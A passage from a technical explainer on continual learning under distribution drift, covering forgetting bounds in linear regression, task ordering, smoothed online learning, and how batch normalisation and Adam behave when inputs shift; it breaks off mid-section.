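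The model already predicts 0 for the first input, which is correct, so training on it changes nothing. For the second input, it predicts 0 instead of 0.71. The two features have equal values in this input, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until they both reach 0.5 and the prediction is correct. The model now predicts 0.5 instead of 0 for the first input, a squared error of 0.25.

Suppose the first feature is snow on the ground, the second is antlers in the frame, and the label is a score for the presence of a deer. The first picture has snow and no deer, and the second has snow, antlers and a deer. The second picture alone doesn't show which feature matters, so the learner gives half the credit to snow, and snowy pictures without deer now get a positive score. Pooled training on both pictures would produce the weights (0, 1).

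Unlike the straight line, this model has improved overall. Its average squared error over the two inputs fell from 0.25 to 0.125, and its weights moved closer to the true ones. Repetition also helps here. Another round of training on the first input and then the second brings the weights to (0.25, 0.75) and cuts the error on the first input from 0.25 to 0.0625. Each further round divides that error by four again.

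### Training as a series of projections

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed this second cause in general. Their motivating example is a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car that is trained in one country and then moved to the next. The task stays the same, but a different landscape can radically change the input distribution.

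In their model, each batch has fewer independent examples than there are weights, so infinitely many sets of weights fit it perfectly. They also assume that at least one set, w*, fits all the batches perfectly, which makes the problem realizable. The learner trains on each batch to convergence, starting from its previous weights and without revisiting earlier batches.

Gradient descent on such a batch ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it started. Geometrically, the learner drops a perpendicular from its current weights onto the set of perfect fits. The error in the weights therefore follows the rule

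w_t − w* = P_t(w_(t−1) − w*)

where P_t is a projection that removes the part of the error lying in the directions batch t covers, and leaves the rest. A projection can't make anything longer, so the weights never move further from w*. But it can turn the error towards a direction that an earlier batch covered, and the model then makes mistakes on that batch again.

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error of the final weights on all the batches so far. The model fits each batch perfectly before moving to the next, so all of this error comes from training on later batches. They scale the data and w* so that forgetting can't exceed 1.

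The angle between two batches determines how much learning the second can make the model forget the first. For batches with one input each, this is the angle between the inputs. Larger batches have several "principal angles", which compare the spaces their inputs span. Evron and colleagues prove that learning one batch and then another causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, if and only if every principal angle is 0° or 90°. At 0°, the model has already learned the direction the batches share and has nothing left to correct there, while at 90°, the correction doesn't affect predictions on the old inputs.

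When the learner alternates between two batches for k steps in total, with k even, forgetting is at most

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) (1 − cos²θ)

for whichever angle θ gives the largest value. Some choice of data reaches this limit. The snow example does, with θ = 45° and k = 2: the formula gives 0.125, which is the average of 0.25 on the first input and 0 on the second. The table compares 45° with 10° in the worst case.

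| Angle between the batches | Forgetting after 2 steps | Forgetting after 20 steps | Squared distance from w* after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 | 0.000002 |
| 10° | 0.015 | 0.0084 | 0.56 |

After each batch has appeared once, the similar pair has caused much less forgetting than the 45° pair, but after ten rounds it has caused nearly 18,000 times as much. Each projection between similar batches removes little of the error, so there is less to forget at first, but the error also takes longer to disappear. Similar batches therefore cause less forgetting in a single pass and can cause more when the batches repeat.

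The last column shows that a model can fit the batches it was trained on without having learned the rule. At 10°, more than half of the squared error in the weights remains after 20 steps. This error has little effect on predictions for either batch because it lies mostly in a direction that neither batch covers, but it could affect predictions for a third batch.

With two batches, the angle between them that causes the most forgetting shrinks as training goes on, from 45° after 2 steps to about 13° after 20. The worst-case forgetting is 0.0094 after 20 steps and about 1/(2ek) after a large number of steps k, where e ≈ 2.718. Repeating the batches therefore eventually removes forgetting at any angle.

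### Slow drift can be the worst case

No such guarantee holds if every batch appears only once. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of k batches for which forgetting falls short of its maximum of 1 by at most a constant times 1/√k. With enough batches in such a sequence, the model's error on earlier batches is close to the maximum, even though one set of weights fits every batch.

Their construction relies on neighbouring batches being similar, and a small example shows why. The true weights stay at (0, 1) and the first input is again (1, 0), but this time the input turns gradually to (0, 1), by the same angle at each step, with one input per batch. The input turns 90° in total in every row of the table, and only the number of steps differs.

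| Turn per batch | Batches after the first | Final weights | Squared error on the first input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 45° | 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.25 |
| 9° | 10 | (0.88, 1) | 0.78 |
| 1° | 90 | (0.99, 1) | 0.97 |

The model learns the whole rule if the input direction changes in a single jump, but if it changes in ninety small steps, the model ends up predicting 0.99 for an input whose label is 0, even though every training label was correct. After each small step, the model's prediction for the next input is already almost right, so training corrects the weights only slightly. The error in the weights hardly shrinks, but it turns with the inputs and stays in the direction that the current batch doesn't cover. At the end of the sequence, that is the direction of the first input.

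In this example, the model badly forgets only the early batches. To bring average forgetting over all batches close to 1, Evron and colleagues put most of the batches near the beginning of the turn, almost at right angles to the last one.

A threshold on the change between neighbouring batches can also miss this kind of drift, as the previous section showed. Real batches should usually be less harmful than the ones in this example, because they contain many different inputs that correct the weights in many directions at once. The example shows that small steps between batches don't prevent forgetting, but not that slow drift is always worse than fast drift.

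### Repeating the batches in a cycle

Some drift repeats, as with seasons or times of day. Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting then goes to zero, provided the problem is realizable. For T batches in a fixed cycle, with T at least 3 and more than T complete cycles, the worst-case forgetting after k steps is at most the smaller of

T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k)

where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent directions that any batch covers. They also prove that the worst case is at least T²/(24ek).

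These bounds are far apart. For twelve monthly batches that repeat every year, the lower bound after 20 years is about 0.009. Forgetting can never exceed 1, and the bound T²/√k takes 1,728 years to fall below that. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (Levinstein, Attia and colleagues, 2025) lists a later bound by Kong and colleagues of T³/k, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, this bound would take 144 years to fall below 1. So the theory guarantees that a cyclic learner eventually stops forgetting, but gives little information about the first few decades of a seasonal stream. A model with few weights may do better, since the other bound depends on d − r.

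### Random order

If the learner instead gets a randomly chosen batch at each step, the factor T² disappears. Evron and colleagues bound the expected forgetting by 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of directions a batch covers. Random order also caused less forgetting than cyclic order in a demonstration with 128 batches in two dimensions.

But the bound grows with the number of weights, so it is of little use for very large models. Four papers have since removed this dependence and improved the rate. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), Evron, Levinstein and colleagues showed that fitting a whole batch to convergence is equivalent to a single SGD step on a modified loss. They could then apply SGD theory, which gave a rate of k^(−1/4). Their guarantees also covered random orders in which no batch repeats, so forgetting can shrink without repetition. Attia, Schliserman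 and colleagues then reached k^(−1/2) in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025).

The next improvement came from work on the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving linear equations one at a time. Each Kaczmarz step finds the nearest point that satisfies one equation, which is the same as fitting a batch with one example. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, obtained a rate of k^(−3/4) and found that their approach could not improve it much further. Two months later, Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, reached a rate of 1/k. Google's Gemini Deep Think suggested the key inequality but gave an invented citation instead of a proof. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro then proved the inequality.

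| Result | Date | Rate | Batches needed for a bound of 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* | April 2025 | k^(−1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* | July 2025 | k^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| Dereziński and Dong | April 2026 | k^(−3/4) | about 460 |
| Dereziński and Dong | June 2026 | 1/k | 100 |

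Only the proofs improved, while the learner's behaviour stayed the same. Levinstein and colleagues had already proved a 1/k bound in 2025, but for a learner with a penalty on parameter change.

Levinstein and colleagues prove that under random order with repetition, no method can guarantee that the average loss over all batches falls faster than 1/k, because the learner has no information about batches it hasn't seen. For example, a type of batch that appears with probability 1/k at each step has about a 37% chance of not appearing in k steps, and it has a weight of 1/k in the average loss.

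The proof of the 1/k rate shows why random order matters. When the learner fits one more batch, its squared distance from w* falls by the square of the correction it makes. With the data scaled as above, this decrease is at least the squared error on that batch before the update. These decreases sum to no more than the initial squared distance, so over k steps the average squared error on the next batch is at most the initial squared distance divided by k. The harder part of the proof is bounding the error of the final weights, which are all the learner keeps, because that error might be larger than the average.

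Dereziński and Dong deal with this by comparing k + 1 random batches with k. Deleting any one of the k + 1 batches leaves k random batches with the same distribution, so the expected fall at the last step equals the effect of deleting one batch, averaged over all k + 1 choices. They prove that these k + 1 effects add up to at most three times the initial squared distance, whatever the batches contain, and dividing this bound by k + 1 gives the rate.

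The argument fails for a drifting stream. If the inputs rotate by 1° per batch, deleting a batch from the middle leaves a 2° jump, which the stream would never have produced.

Schliserman and Koren (2026) give a simpler proof in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* and state the result for forgetting itself. This takes an extra step because the final weights depend on the batches already seen, but not on a fresh one. They define the loss on a batch as half the squared distance from the weights to the nearest weights that fit the batch perfectly. For linear regression, they show that expected forgetting after k random batches is at most 10/k times the initial squared distance from w*. If the initial distance is 1, a thousand batches are enough to guarantee expected forgetting of at most 0.01. Their results also cover some forms of linear classification,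 with a larger constant and an extra factor of log²(ek).

All these forgetting rates require both a realizable problem and a random order. The straight line fitted to y = x² violates the first condition, and its error on the other range stays at 241/180 however often the batches repeat. The slowly turning inputs violate the random-order condition. Levinstein and colleagues note that common benchmarks build in a random order by splitting or permuting a dataset at random. A method's results on such a benchmark may therefore understate how much it would forget in a stream that drifts steadily in one direction.

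If the batches still come in random order but the problem is not realizable, smaller steps help. Schliserman and Koren also analyse this case for convex losses, with one gradient step per random draw instead of training to convergence. Their bound on the excess loss has an additional term, proportional to the step size and to the variance of the gradients at the pooled best fit. For the two lines, those gradients are +1/12 and −1/12, so the variance is 1/144. In random order the two biases behave like noise, and small steps average them out. If the second range came only after the first ended, small steps would only delay the move to the second line.

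### Does it help to choose the order?

The person who collects the data can sometimes choose its order, even though the learner can't. For instance, the company with the pedestrian detector could decide which country to visit next.

In *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), Bell and Lawrence compared different orders of the same batches. One experiment used 21 sets of three batches, in which the inputs shifted but the boundary between the classes did not. Contrary to their expectation, results were often better when neighbouring batches were dissimilar, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

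The projection picture explains why. A larger correction brings the weights closer to w*, and the learner makes larger corrections on batches that differ from what it has just seen. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) turn this into a rule under which the learner always trains next on the batch that would cause the largest correction. A version that needs less computation picks the batch on which the current model has the largest error. With the turning inputs, a learner following either rule would go straight from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and find the true weights at the second step.

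These greedy orders beat random ones in their experiments. One experiment used 50 random regression problems with 100 weights each. In another, they trained a linear classifier on features from a pretrained image network, using 50 two-class problems made from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. Estimating the errors from only 1% of the data worked about as well. (The image experiment also penalised parameter changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of order as cleanly as the regression experiment.)

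But a greedy order can also fail badly if each batch appears only once. For any number of weights d ≥ 30, Tsipory and colleagues construct d − 1 realizable batches on which both greedy rules end with an average loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d). This lower bound stays near 0.12 as the number of batches grows, while the upper bound on the loss for random order goes to zero. If the greedy learner is allowed to return to old batches, its loss falls at least as fast as k^(−1/3), up to a constant.

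They also tried a compromise that starts greedily and switches to random order once the corrections become small. It keeps the guarantee for random order without repetition. In their experiments, it did better than random order but worse than fully greedy order.

Less is known about misspecified models. Cao and colleagues' upper bound on forgetting is smaller when similar batches are kept apart, if each batch has enough examples, and otherwise when they are put together. But an order with a smaller upper bound need not cause less forgetting.

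Natural drift tends to put similar batches next to each other, which is the opposite of what the greedy rules do. Whether this is bad depends on the target distribution. Tsipory and colleagues note that similar neighbours may be preferable if the model must predict well while it is still learning. When the inputs turn by 1° per batch, the squared error on each new input, measured before the model trains on it, never exceeds about 0.0003. Checking the model only on the next batch would therefore miss the error on the first input, which rises to 0.97.

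## Which learning guarantees survive when inputs drift?

A learner that keeps every past example and refits its model from scratch does not forget, but it can still predict badly when the next input comes from a region where it has little data. Online learning theory studies this problem in rounds. In round t, the learner uses the data so far to choose a model f_t, receives an input x_t, predicts its label and then sees the true label y_t. The goal is to keep the total loss of these predictions low over T rounds.

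### How an adversary defeats a threshold

Suppose each input x is a number between 0 and 1, and its true label is 1 if x is at least θ and 0 otherwise. The learner is given the form of this rule but not the value of θ. The true θ must lie between the largest input it has seen with label 0 and the smallest with label 1, so if the learner picks a threshold in this gap, it can make mistakes only on inputs inside the gap.

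With i.i.d. inputs, such mistakes soon become rare. After n examples, the next input lands in the gap only if it is closer to θ than all the others on its side. At most two of the n + 1 inputs can be the closest on their side, and each input is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability is at most 2/(n + 1). Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to fewer than 19 expected mistakes.

An adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the inputs, could always place the next one in the middle of the gap. If the adversary draws the threshold θ at random before the first round and never changes it, each midpoint's label is a fair coin flip, whatever the past data. Any learner then makes 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds, even if it stores all the data, and even though the labels contain no noise and one threshold fits them all. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional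 Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) use a binary search of this kind to show which streams are impossible to learn from.

After 20 rounds, the learner has narrowed θ down to a gap about a millionth wide. It would be right on almost all uniformly distributed inputs and makes no errors on past ones, but it still gets the next input wrong.

Thresholds are among the simplest classes of models, as measured by the VC dimension, the usual measure of complexity for classifiers. It is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, since no threshold can give label 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from i.i.d. data, but the example shows that it isn't enough for arbitrary inputs.

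### Smooth data

The halving adversary puts all its probability on a single point. A condition called smoothness rules this out. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, call a stream σ-smooth if some base distribution μ satisfies

p_t(x) ≤ μ(x)/σ

in every round, where p_t is the density of the next input given everything that has happened so far. At σ = 1 the inputs are i.i.d. draws from μ. At σ = 0.1, a region that has 1% of the probability under μ can have at most 10% in any round. Within these limits, the next distribution may depend on the past, including the learner's mistakes.

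The Gaussian stream from an earlier section, whose mean rises from 0 to 5 over 51 batches, is smooth with σ of about 0.23 when the base is a normal distribution centred on 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.85. The first batch can't be the base, because the density ratio between a later batch and the first has no upper limit, but smoothness allows a different base. Any K distributions fixed in advance are smooth with σ = 1/K when the base is their average.

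Blanchard and colleagues relaxed this condition to "generalized smoothness", which requires only that regions with very little probability under μ also have very little in every round, uniformly over the distributions the adversary may use. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for learning every class of finite VC dimension. Without it, the adversary can run a binary search over infinitely many separate regions, each of which it can give at least some fixed probability. Normal distributions with unbounded means fail the condition. A stream whose mean rises steadily forever might still be easy to learn from, because the theorem concerns the worst order in which the distributions could arrive.

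### Empirical risk minimisation on smooth data

Block and colleagues analysed ERM with squared loss, where f_t minimises the squared error on all earlier examples. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Every function in the model class F takes values between −1 and 1.
- The inputs are σ-smooth given the full history, labels included.
- The class is well-specified: it contains a fixed function f* that gives the average label at every input, whatever happened before, and the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

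Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected cumulative error is then at most

E[Σ (f_t(x_t) − f*(x_t))²] ≲ (1/σ) √(C(F) T)

where C(F) is the complexity of the class, such as its VC dimension d. Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, cite a sharper form of the result with 1/√σ in place of 1/σ. The learner doesn't need to know μ or σ. With i.i.d. data, the total would grow only as d log T.

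The proof has three steps.

The learner fitted f_t to past inputs, but x_t may come from a new distribution. The first step, **decoupling**, replaces x_t with fresh draws from the distributions of earlier rounds. For a fixed point z, a round is a "surprise" if the density at z is more than K times its average so far. Block and colleagues prove that at most a fraction ε of the rounds can be surprises when K is at least 2 log(T)/ε. In all other rounds, the density at z is at most K times its past average, so the error on x_t is at most K times the average error on fresh draws from the past. Let A be the sum of those average errors over all rounds. Ignoring σ and logarithms, surprises add at most about εT to the total error, and the other rounds add at most about A/ε. The best choice of ε makes the sum of these bounds 2√(AT). With i.i.d. data, the density at z never changes, so there are no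 surprises and the total is of order A.

The second step, **norm comparison**, replaces the fresh draws with the inputs that actually occurred. For all functions in the class at once, the squared error on fresh draws is at most about twice the error on the actual inputs, plus a term of order C(F) log(T/σ). Without the factor of two, the extra term would be of order √T. This step uses smoothness to treat each input as a selection from roughly log(T)/σ independent draws from μ.

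**Error on seen data.** The third step bounds how far f_t is from f* on the inputs the learner trained on. ERM fits the past labels at least as well as f* does, so it can differ from f* there only by fitting noise. The total squared error over the past inputs is of order C(F), or C(F)/t per input. Summing C(F)/t over the rounds makes A about C(F) log T, so √(AT) is √(C(F) T) up to logarithms.

### Can a learner do better?

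Block and colleagues show that the √T rate is unavoidable for ERM. In their example, all labels are 0, and the learner always puts its threshold just above the largest input so far, which is a valid ERM choice. It therefore makes a mistake whenever a new input is larger than all earlier ones. The inputs are uniform over a window of width σ, which moves up slightly after each mistake.

With σ = 0.5 and T = 10,000, the adversary can use steps of 0.005. After each step, at least 1% of the window lies above the old record, so each round has at least a 1% chance of a mistake. The window can move 100 times before it reaches the end of the interval, so the learner makes about 100 mistakes. With i.i.d. uniform inputs, the same learner would make about 10 mistakes, one for each new record.

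A learner with the highest possible threshold would make no mistakes in this example. But Blanchard (2024) proves in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* that for some classes of VC dimension d, every algorithm makes at least about √(dT(1 − σ)/σ) mistakes on some smooth stream, even with noiseless labels.

A slowed-down version of the halving adversary shows why. In each round, it presents the next midpoint with probability 1%, up to 100 midpoints in total, and otherwise presents a dummy input with a known label. A base distribution that gives 0.5% to each of the 100 midpoints and 50% to the dummy makes this stream smooth with σ = 0.5. Any learner makes about 48 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds. Smoothness alone doesn't help because the learner isn't given the base distribution. If it were, it could infer nearly all the labels from the list of midpoints.

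The table compares the rates, ignoring constants, complexity and σ.

| Inputs | Growth of total error | Average error at T = 10,000 | Rounds needed for an average of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | log T | 0.0009 | about 9,100 |
| Smooth, with σ below 1 | √T | 0.01 | 1,000,000 |
| Chosen freely by an adversary | T | does not shrink | no number is enough |

Drift within the smoothness limit therefore slows learning by a factor of about eleven at this length, but doesn't prevent it. The constants are too large for the bound to predict the error of a real system. Block and colleagues' explicit bound contains a factor of 20 log³(T)/σ and exceeds the largest possible total error until T is above two billion.

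The smooth-data bounds allow the distribution to change in every round. If it changes only between large batches and the labels are noiseless, we can apply the i.i.d. argument to each batch separately, because a threshold that fits all the data also fits the current batch. For ten batches of 1,000 examples, this gives at most 14 expected mistakes per batch, or 140 in total. The expression √(T/σ), with T = 10,000 and σ = 1/10, gives 316.

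### Where ERM fails

The inputs must be smooth given past labels as well as past inputs. Chen and Yu construct a well-specified stream that satisfies only the weaker condition, smoothness given past inputs, and ERM fails on it in every round after the first.

In their example, the true function is 0 everywhere and the labels are noise, spread uniformly between −1/4 and 1/4. For each nonzero θ in that range, the class contains a function that equals θ everywhere except at the fractional part of Tθ, where it equals 1. ERM sets θ to the mean of the past labels. The next input is the fractional part of T times that mean, which is the point where the chosen function equals 1, so ERM predicts 1 instead of 0.

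Given only the past inputs, the next input is smoothly distributed, because a tiny change in the mean changes the fractional part a lot, but someone who also knew the labels could calculate it exactly. The functions are artificial, but active learners also use past labels to choose inputs, so the bound for ERM applies to them only if the inputs they choose remain smoothly distributed given those labels.

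Learning is still possible under the weaker condition. Chen and Yu's algorithm, Hedge-Cover, has a total excess loss of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors, even with arbitrary bounded labels, where d is the pseudo-dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to real-valued functions. But it isn't a practical replacement for ERM, because it keeps a weighted collection of (2T + 1)^T prediction strategies, or about 17 trillion for ten rounds.

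ERM can also fail if the labels are arbitrary, even when the input never changes. Suppose the learner can choose only between "always 0" and "always 1", and the adversary always gives the opposite of ERM's prediction. ERM is wrong every time, while the better constant is wrong at most half the time. Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, fix this by adding fresh random noise to the loss of each past example before every refit, so that a single label can't reliably flip the choice of model. For binary classification, their learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most about d√(T/σ), and the learner doesn't need to know μ, σ or T. Blanchard's earlier method, R-Cover, has a bound smaller by a factor of √d but needs far more computation than the new method, which fits one model per round.

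Many classifiers are trained with log loss, which is infinite when the correct label gets zero probability. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) avoid this by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. If the class contains the true label probabilities and has complexity d, the total excess loss is at most of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Earlier work achieves order d when the learner knows the base distribution, so the slower rate comes from not knowing where inputs may appear.

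### Static and dynamic regret

The comparison with the best fixed model is called static regret:

Σ ℓ(f_t; x_t, y_t) − min over f in F of Σ ℓ(f; x_t, y_t)

Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best model for each step, the more demanding comparison described earlier. "Best" means lowest expected loss under that step's distribution, because a model chosen after seeing a single noisy label could fit the noise.

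Static and dynamic regret can differ widely on a drifting stream. In the earlier five-batch example, where the share of type B rises from 10% to 90%, the learner that predicts with its fit to the previous batch had an average avoidable error of 0.04. The best fixed number for the same batches is 0.6, which has an average avoidable error of 0.05. The learner's static regret is therefore −0.01 per batch, but its dynamic regret is 0.04 per batch because its fit is always one batch old.

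No learner can keep dynamic regret low on every stream. If the share of type B jumped at random between 0 and 1, the best number for each batch would have no error, while any learner would have an average error of at least 0.25. Guarantees for dynamic regret therefore have to assume a limit on how far or how unpredictably the best model moves. In a well-specified stream with pure covariate shift, the best model doesn't move, because f* is best at every step. So Block and colleagues' bound on the distance from f* also bounds dynamic regret under squared loss.

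### From an online learner to one fixed model

Many applications need a single model at the end of training, and online-to-batch conversion is a standard way to get one. It runs the online learner once through n examples, keeps the models f_1 to f_n, and picks one at random. The learner chose f_t before it saw example t, so with i.i.d. data the loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of the risk R(f_t). Averaging over t shows that the expected risk of the random pick exceeds the best model's risk by at most the expected static regret divided by n. If the expected regret is 100 over 10,000 examples, the excess is at most 0.01.

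Under drift, the loss on example t estimates R_t(f_t), the risk under the distribution at step t. A low average loss shows that the models were good when the learner used them, but not that any one of them is good on a fixed target. In the previous section's example of slowly turning inputs, each model was nearly correct on the next input, but a model picked at random from that run would have an average squared error of about 0.5 on the first input. That learner trained only on the newest input, but conversion can fail in the same way for a learner that stores every input, because it may pick a model trained before the later inputs arrived.

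Some online-to-batch conversions still hold if the drift dies out. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, cite bounds by Agarwal and Duchi for stable online learners on data whose distribution converges and whose dependence on the past fades.

### Bounds for dependent and drifting data

A stream can violate the i.i.d. assumption because examples depend on one another, because their distribution changes, or both. *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2016) gives bounds with a separate term for each problem.

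The mixing coefficient β(a) measures dependence as how much, on average, learning all the data so far changes the distribution of data at least a steps ahead. If β(a) goes to zero as a grows, the stream is "β-mixing". The proof divides the stream into blocks, for example 10,000 examples into 200 blocks of 50. At least 50 examples separate any two odd-numbered blocks, so the proof can treat the odd blocks as independent. Doing so adds a small amount, β(50) for each gap, to the probability that the guarantee fails. The proof treats the even blocks the same way. The guarantee is then based on about 100 independent blocks of each kind, not 10,000 independent examples.

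The discrepancy between two times measures drift as the largest difference in expected loss that any model in the class shows between them. One bound on error under drift includes the average discrepancy between the training examples and the target.

Their 2018 paper drops the mixing assumption and lets the learner give example t a weight q_t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

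expected next loss ≤ Σ q_t ℓ_t + disc(q) + 2α + M‖q‖₂ √(2 log(N/δ))

where ℓ_t is the model's loss on example t and M is the largest possible loss. N is the expected number of functions needed to approximate the class to within α along the stream. The discrepancy disc(q) is the largest value, over the class, of the expected next loss minus the weighted average of the expected past losses, each given the data before it. When the weights are positive and add up to 1, 1/‖q‖₂² is the effective sample size from the first section.

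The five-batch example shows the trade-off in choosing the weights. If the next batch resembles batch 5, the discrepancy is the difference between 0.9 and the weighted share of type B in the training data. The table adds the last term of the bound for δ = 0.05 and omits the complexity of the class.

| Equal weights on | Discrepancy | Sum with 20 examples per batch | Sum with 200 examples per batch |
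|---|---|---|---|
| All five batches | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Last two batches | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Last batch only | 0 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Including some older data helps when batches are small, but the latest batch is enough when they are large. Larger batches shrink the sampling term in the generalization bound but not the discrepancy between past and current distributions, so the bound need not approach zero. Kuznetsov and Mohri show that this discrepancy can be estimated from data under some additional assumptions, which lets an algorithm choose how much weight to give each batch.

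Low discrepancy alone isn't sufficient. For thresholds and worst-case inputs, at least 2^T functions are needed, so the logarithm of that number grows at least as fast as T and the last term never shrinks.

Low discrepancy is also not necessary for good predictions. A quadratic model fits y = x² exactly on both [0, 1] and [1, 2], but the discrepancy between the two ranges is still positive because other quadratics in the class have different errors on each range. The bound doesn't rely on P(y|x) staying fixed, so it also covers concept drift, but it can be far too pessimistic for a well-specified model under pure covariate shift.

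## What goes wrong when a deep network is trained on a drifting stream?

Deep networks can forget for the same reasons as linear models, but the usual way of training them adds other problems. Training keeps running averages of recent activations and gradients, and the learning rate usually follows a schedule fixed in advance. These work well while the input distribution stays the same. When it drifts, the averages still reflect the old data, and the learning rate may already be too low for the model to adapt.

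Experiments on this differ in what changes from one batch (usually called a "task") to the next, and only some keep the labelling rule fixed.

| Benchmark | What changes between batches | Does the labelling rule stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted pixels | Each batch scrambles the pixel positions in its own way | Yes, though the batches hardly overlap in input space |
| Rotated digits | The angle of the images | Yes, as long as sixes and nines stay distinguishable |
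| Visual domains | Photographs, then sketches, then paintings | Yes, a sketched dog is still a dog |
| Split classes | Which classes appear | Each picture keeps its label, but the network must also learn new labels |
| Shuffled labels | The labels of the same images | No |
| Web text by date | Topics, style and facts | No |

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, works on mini-batches despite its name. During training, it subtracts the mini-batch mean from each unit's signal and divides by the mini-batch standard deviation. At prediction time there may be only one input, so the network uses running averages from training instead. After each mini-batch with mean μ_B, the running mean changes by

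μ ← μ + η(μ_B − μ)

usually with η = 0.1. Suppose a signal has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the old inputs, and its mean suddenly jumps to 4. After k more mini-batches the running mean is 4(1 − 0.9^k). It gets halfway to the new value in 7 mini-batches, 90% of the way in 22 and 99% in 44. For the first few steps the running mean suits neither the old inputs nor the new ones, and after that it suits only the new ones.

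A typical old input, which the layer used to normalise to 0, now comes out at −4. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If we ignore the layer's learned scale and offset, the unit outputs zero for all but about 3 in 100,000 old inputs, so the model can fail on them even if none of its weights have changed. Training on the pooled old and new inputs would have given a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.24, which puts typical old and new inputs at −0.9 and +0.9. The training loss does not reveal the problem, because in training each mini-batch is centred on its own mean.

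In *Continual Normalization*, Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022) measured how much of a network's forgetting comes from these averages. They trained a network with two hidden layers on five batches of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels permuted differently in each batch. They then kept every weight and recomputed only the normalisation statistics, using the training data from all five batches. Average accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.9%, and forgetting fell from 18.7 to 15.1 percentage points, so outdated statistics accounted for about a fifth of the forgetting. Their full effect may be larger, because normalising with one batch at a time also influences the weights, and recomputing the statistics afterwards can't undo that.

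Group normalisation avoids the problem by computing its statistics within each example. On CIFAR-100 split by class, with some replay of old examples, Pham and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting from 9.2 to 7.4 points but learned each new batch less well. Its final accuracy was therefore 63.4%, against 65.0% for batch normalisation. Applying group normalisation first and batch normalisation second gave 67.5%. *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* (2023) later reported gains of up to 7.7% on split classes from balancing the statistics across batches.

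One response to drift is to recompute the batch normalization statistics from the inputs the model is about to classify. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, did this with networks trained offline. Accuracy improved on artificially corrupted images, but the results were weaker on more natural shifts. You, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, found that the same change cut accuracy from 77.2% to 57.9% on one collection of image datasets. They argue that the new statistics don't match weights trained with the old ones, so for classification they mixed the two and gave the old statistics 90% of the weight.

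### Momentum and Adam

Plain SGD uses only the current gradient. SGD with momentum adds up recent gradients, and with the usual coefficient of 0.9, a gradient that stays constant eventually moves the weights ten times as far per step as in plain SGD. Adam, a widely used optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

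It then changes the parameter by −γm/√v, where γ is the learning rate. (This omits a small constant and a correction for the first steps of training.) If the gradient is constant, m/√v has size 1, so every step has size γ. After a sudden shift, the step size no longer equals γ, because v adapts 100 times more slowly than m.

Adam can take steps much larger than the learning rate when the inputs shift. Suppose the network has converged on the old inputs, so that a parameter's gradient is only noise of size 0.01 around zero. If the shift raises the gradient to 1, Adam's first step is 3 times the learning rate, and if the gradient stays at 1, the steps grow to about 6.5 times the learning rate by the twelfth. The first ten steps move the parameter by 55 times the learning rate in total, compared with 10 times if Adam's state is reset at the shift. If a steady gradient instead drops from 1 to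 0.01, Adam's steps become too small, and they are still only a tenth of the learning rate after 4,600 updates.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) also describes the optimiser's state as biased towards earlier data, and lists periodic resets among the remedies others have proposed. A reset requires knowing when the shift happened, which is easy in a benchmark with marked boundaries but harder on a real stream.

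### Learning rates that decay

Classical convergence results for SGD use step sizes that shrink towards zero, so that the noise in the gradients averages out. This also makes the learner slow to respond to change. Consider again a model that predicts one number θ for every input, and updates it after each label y by

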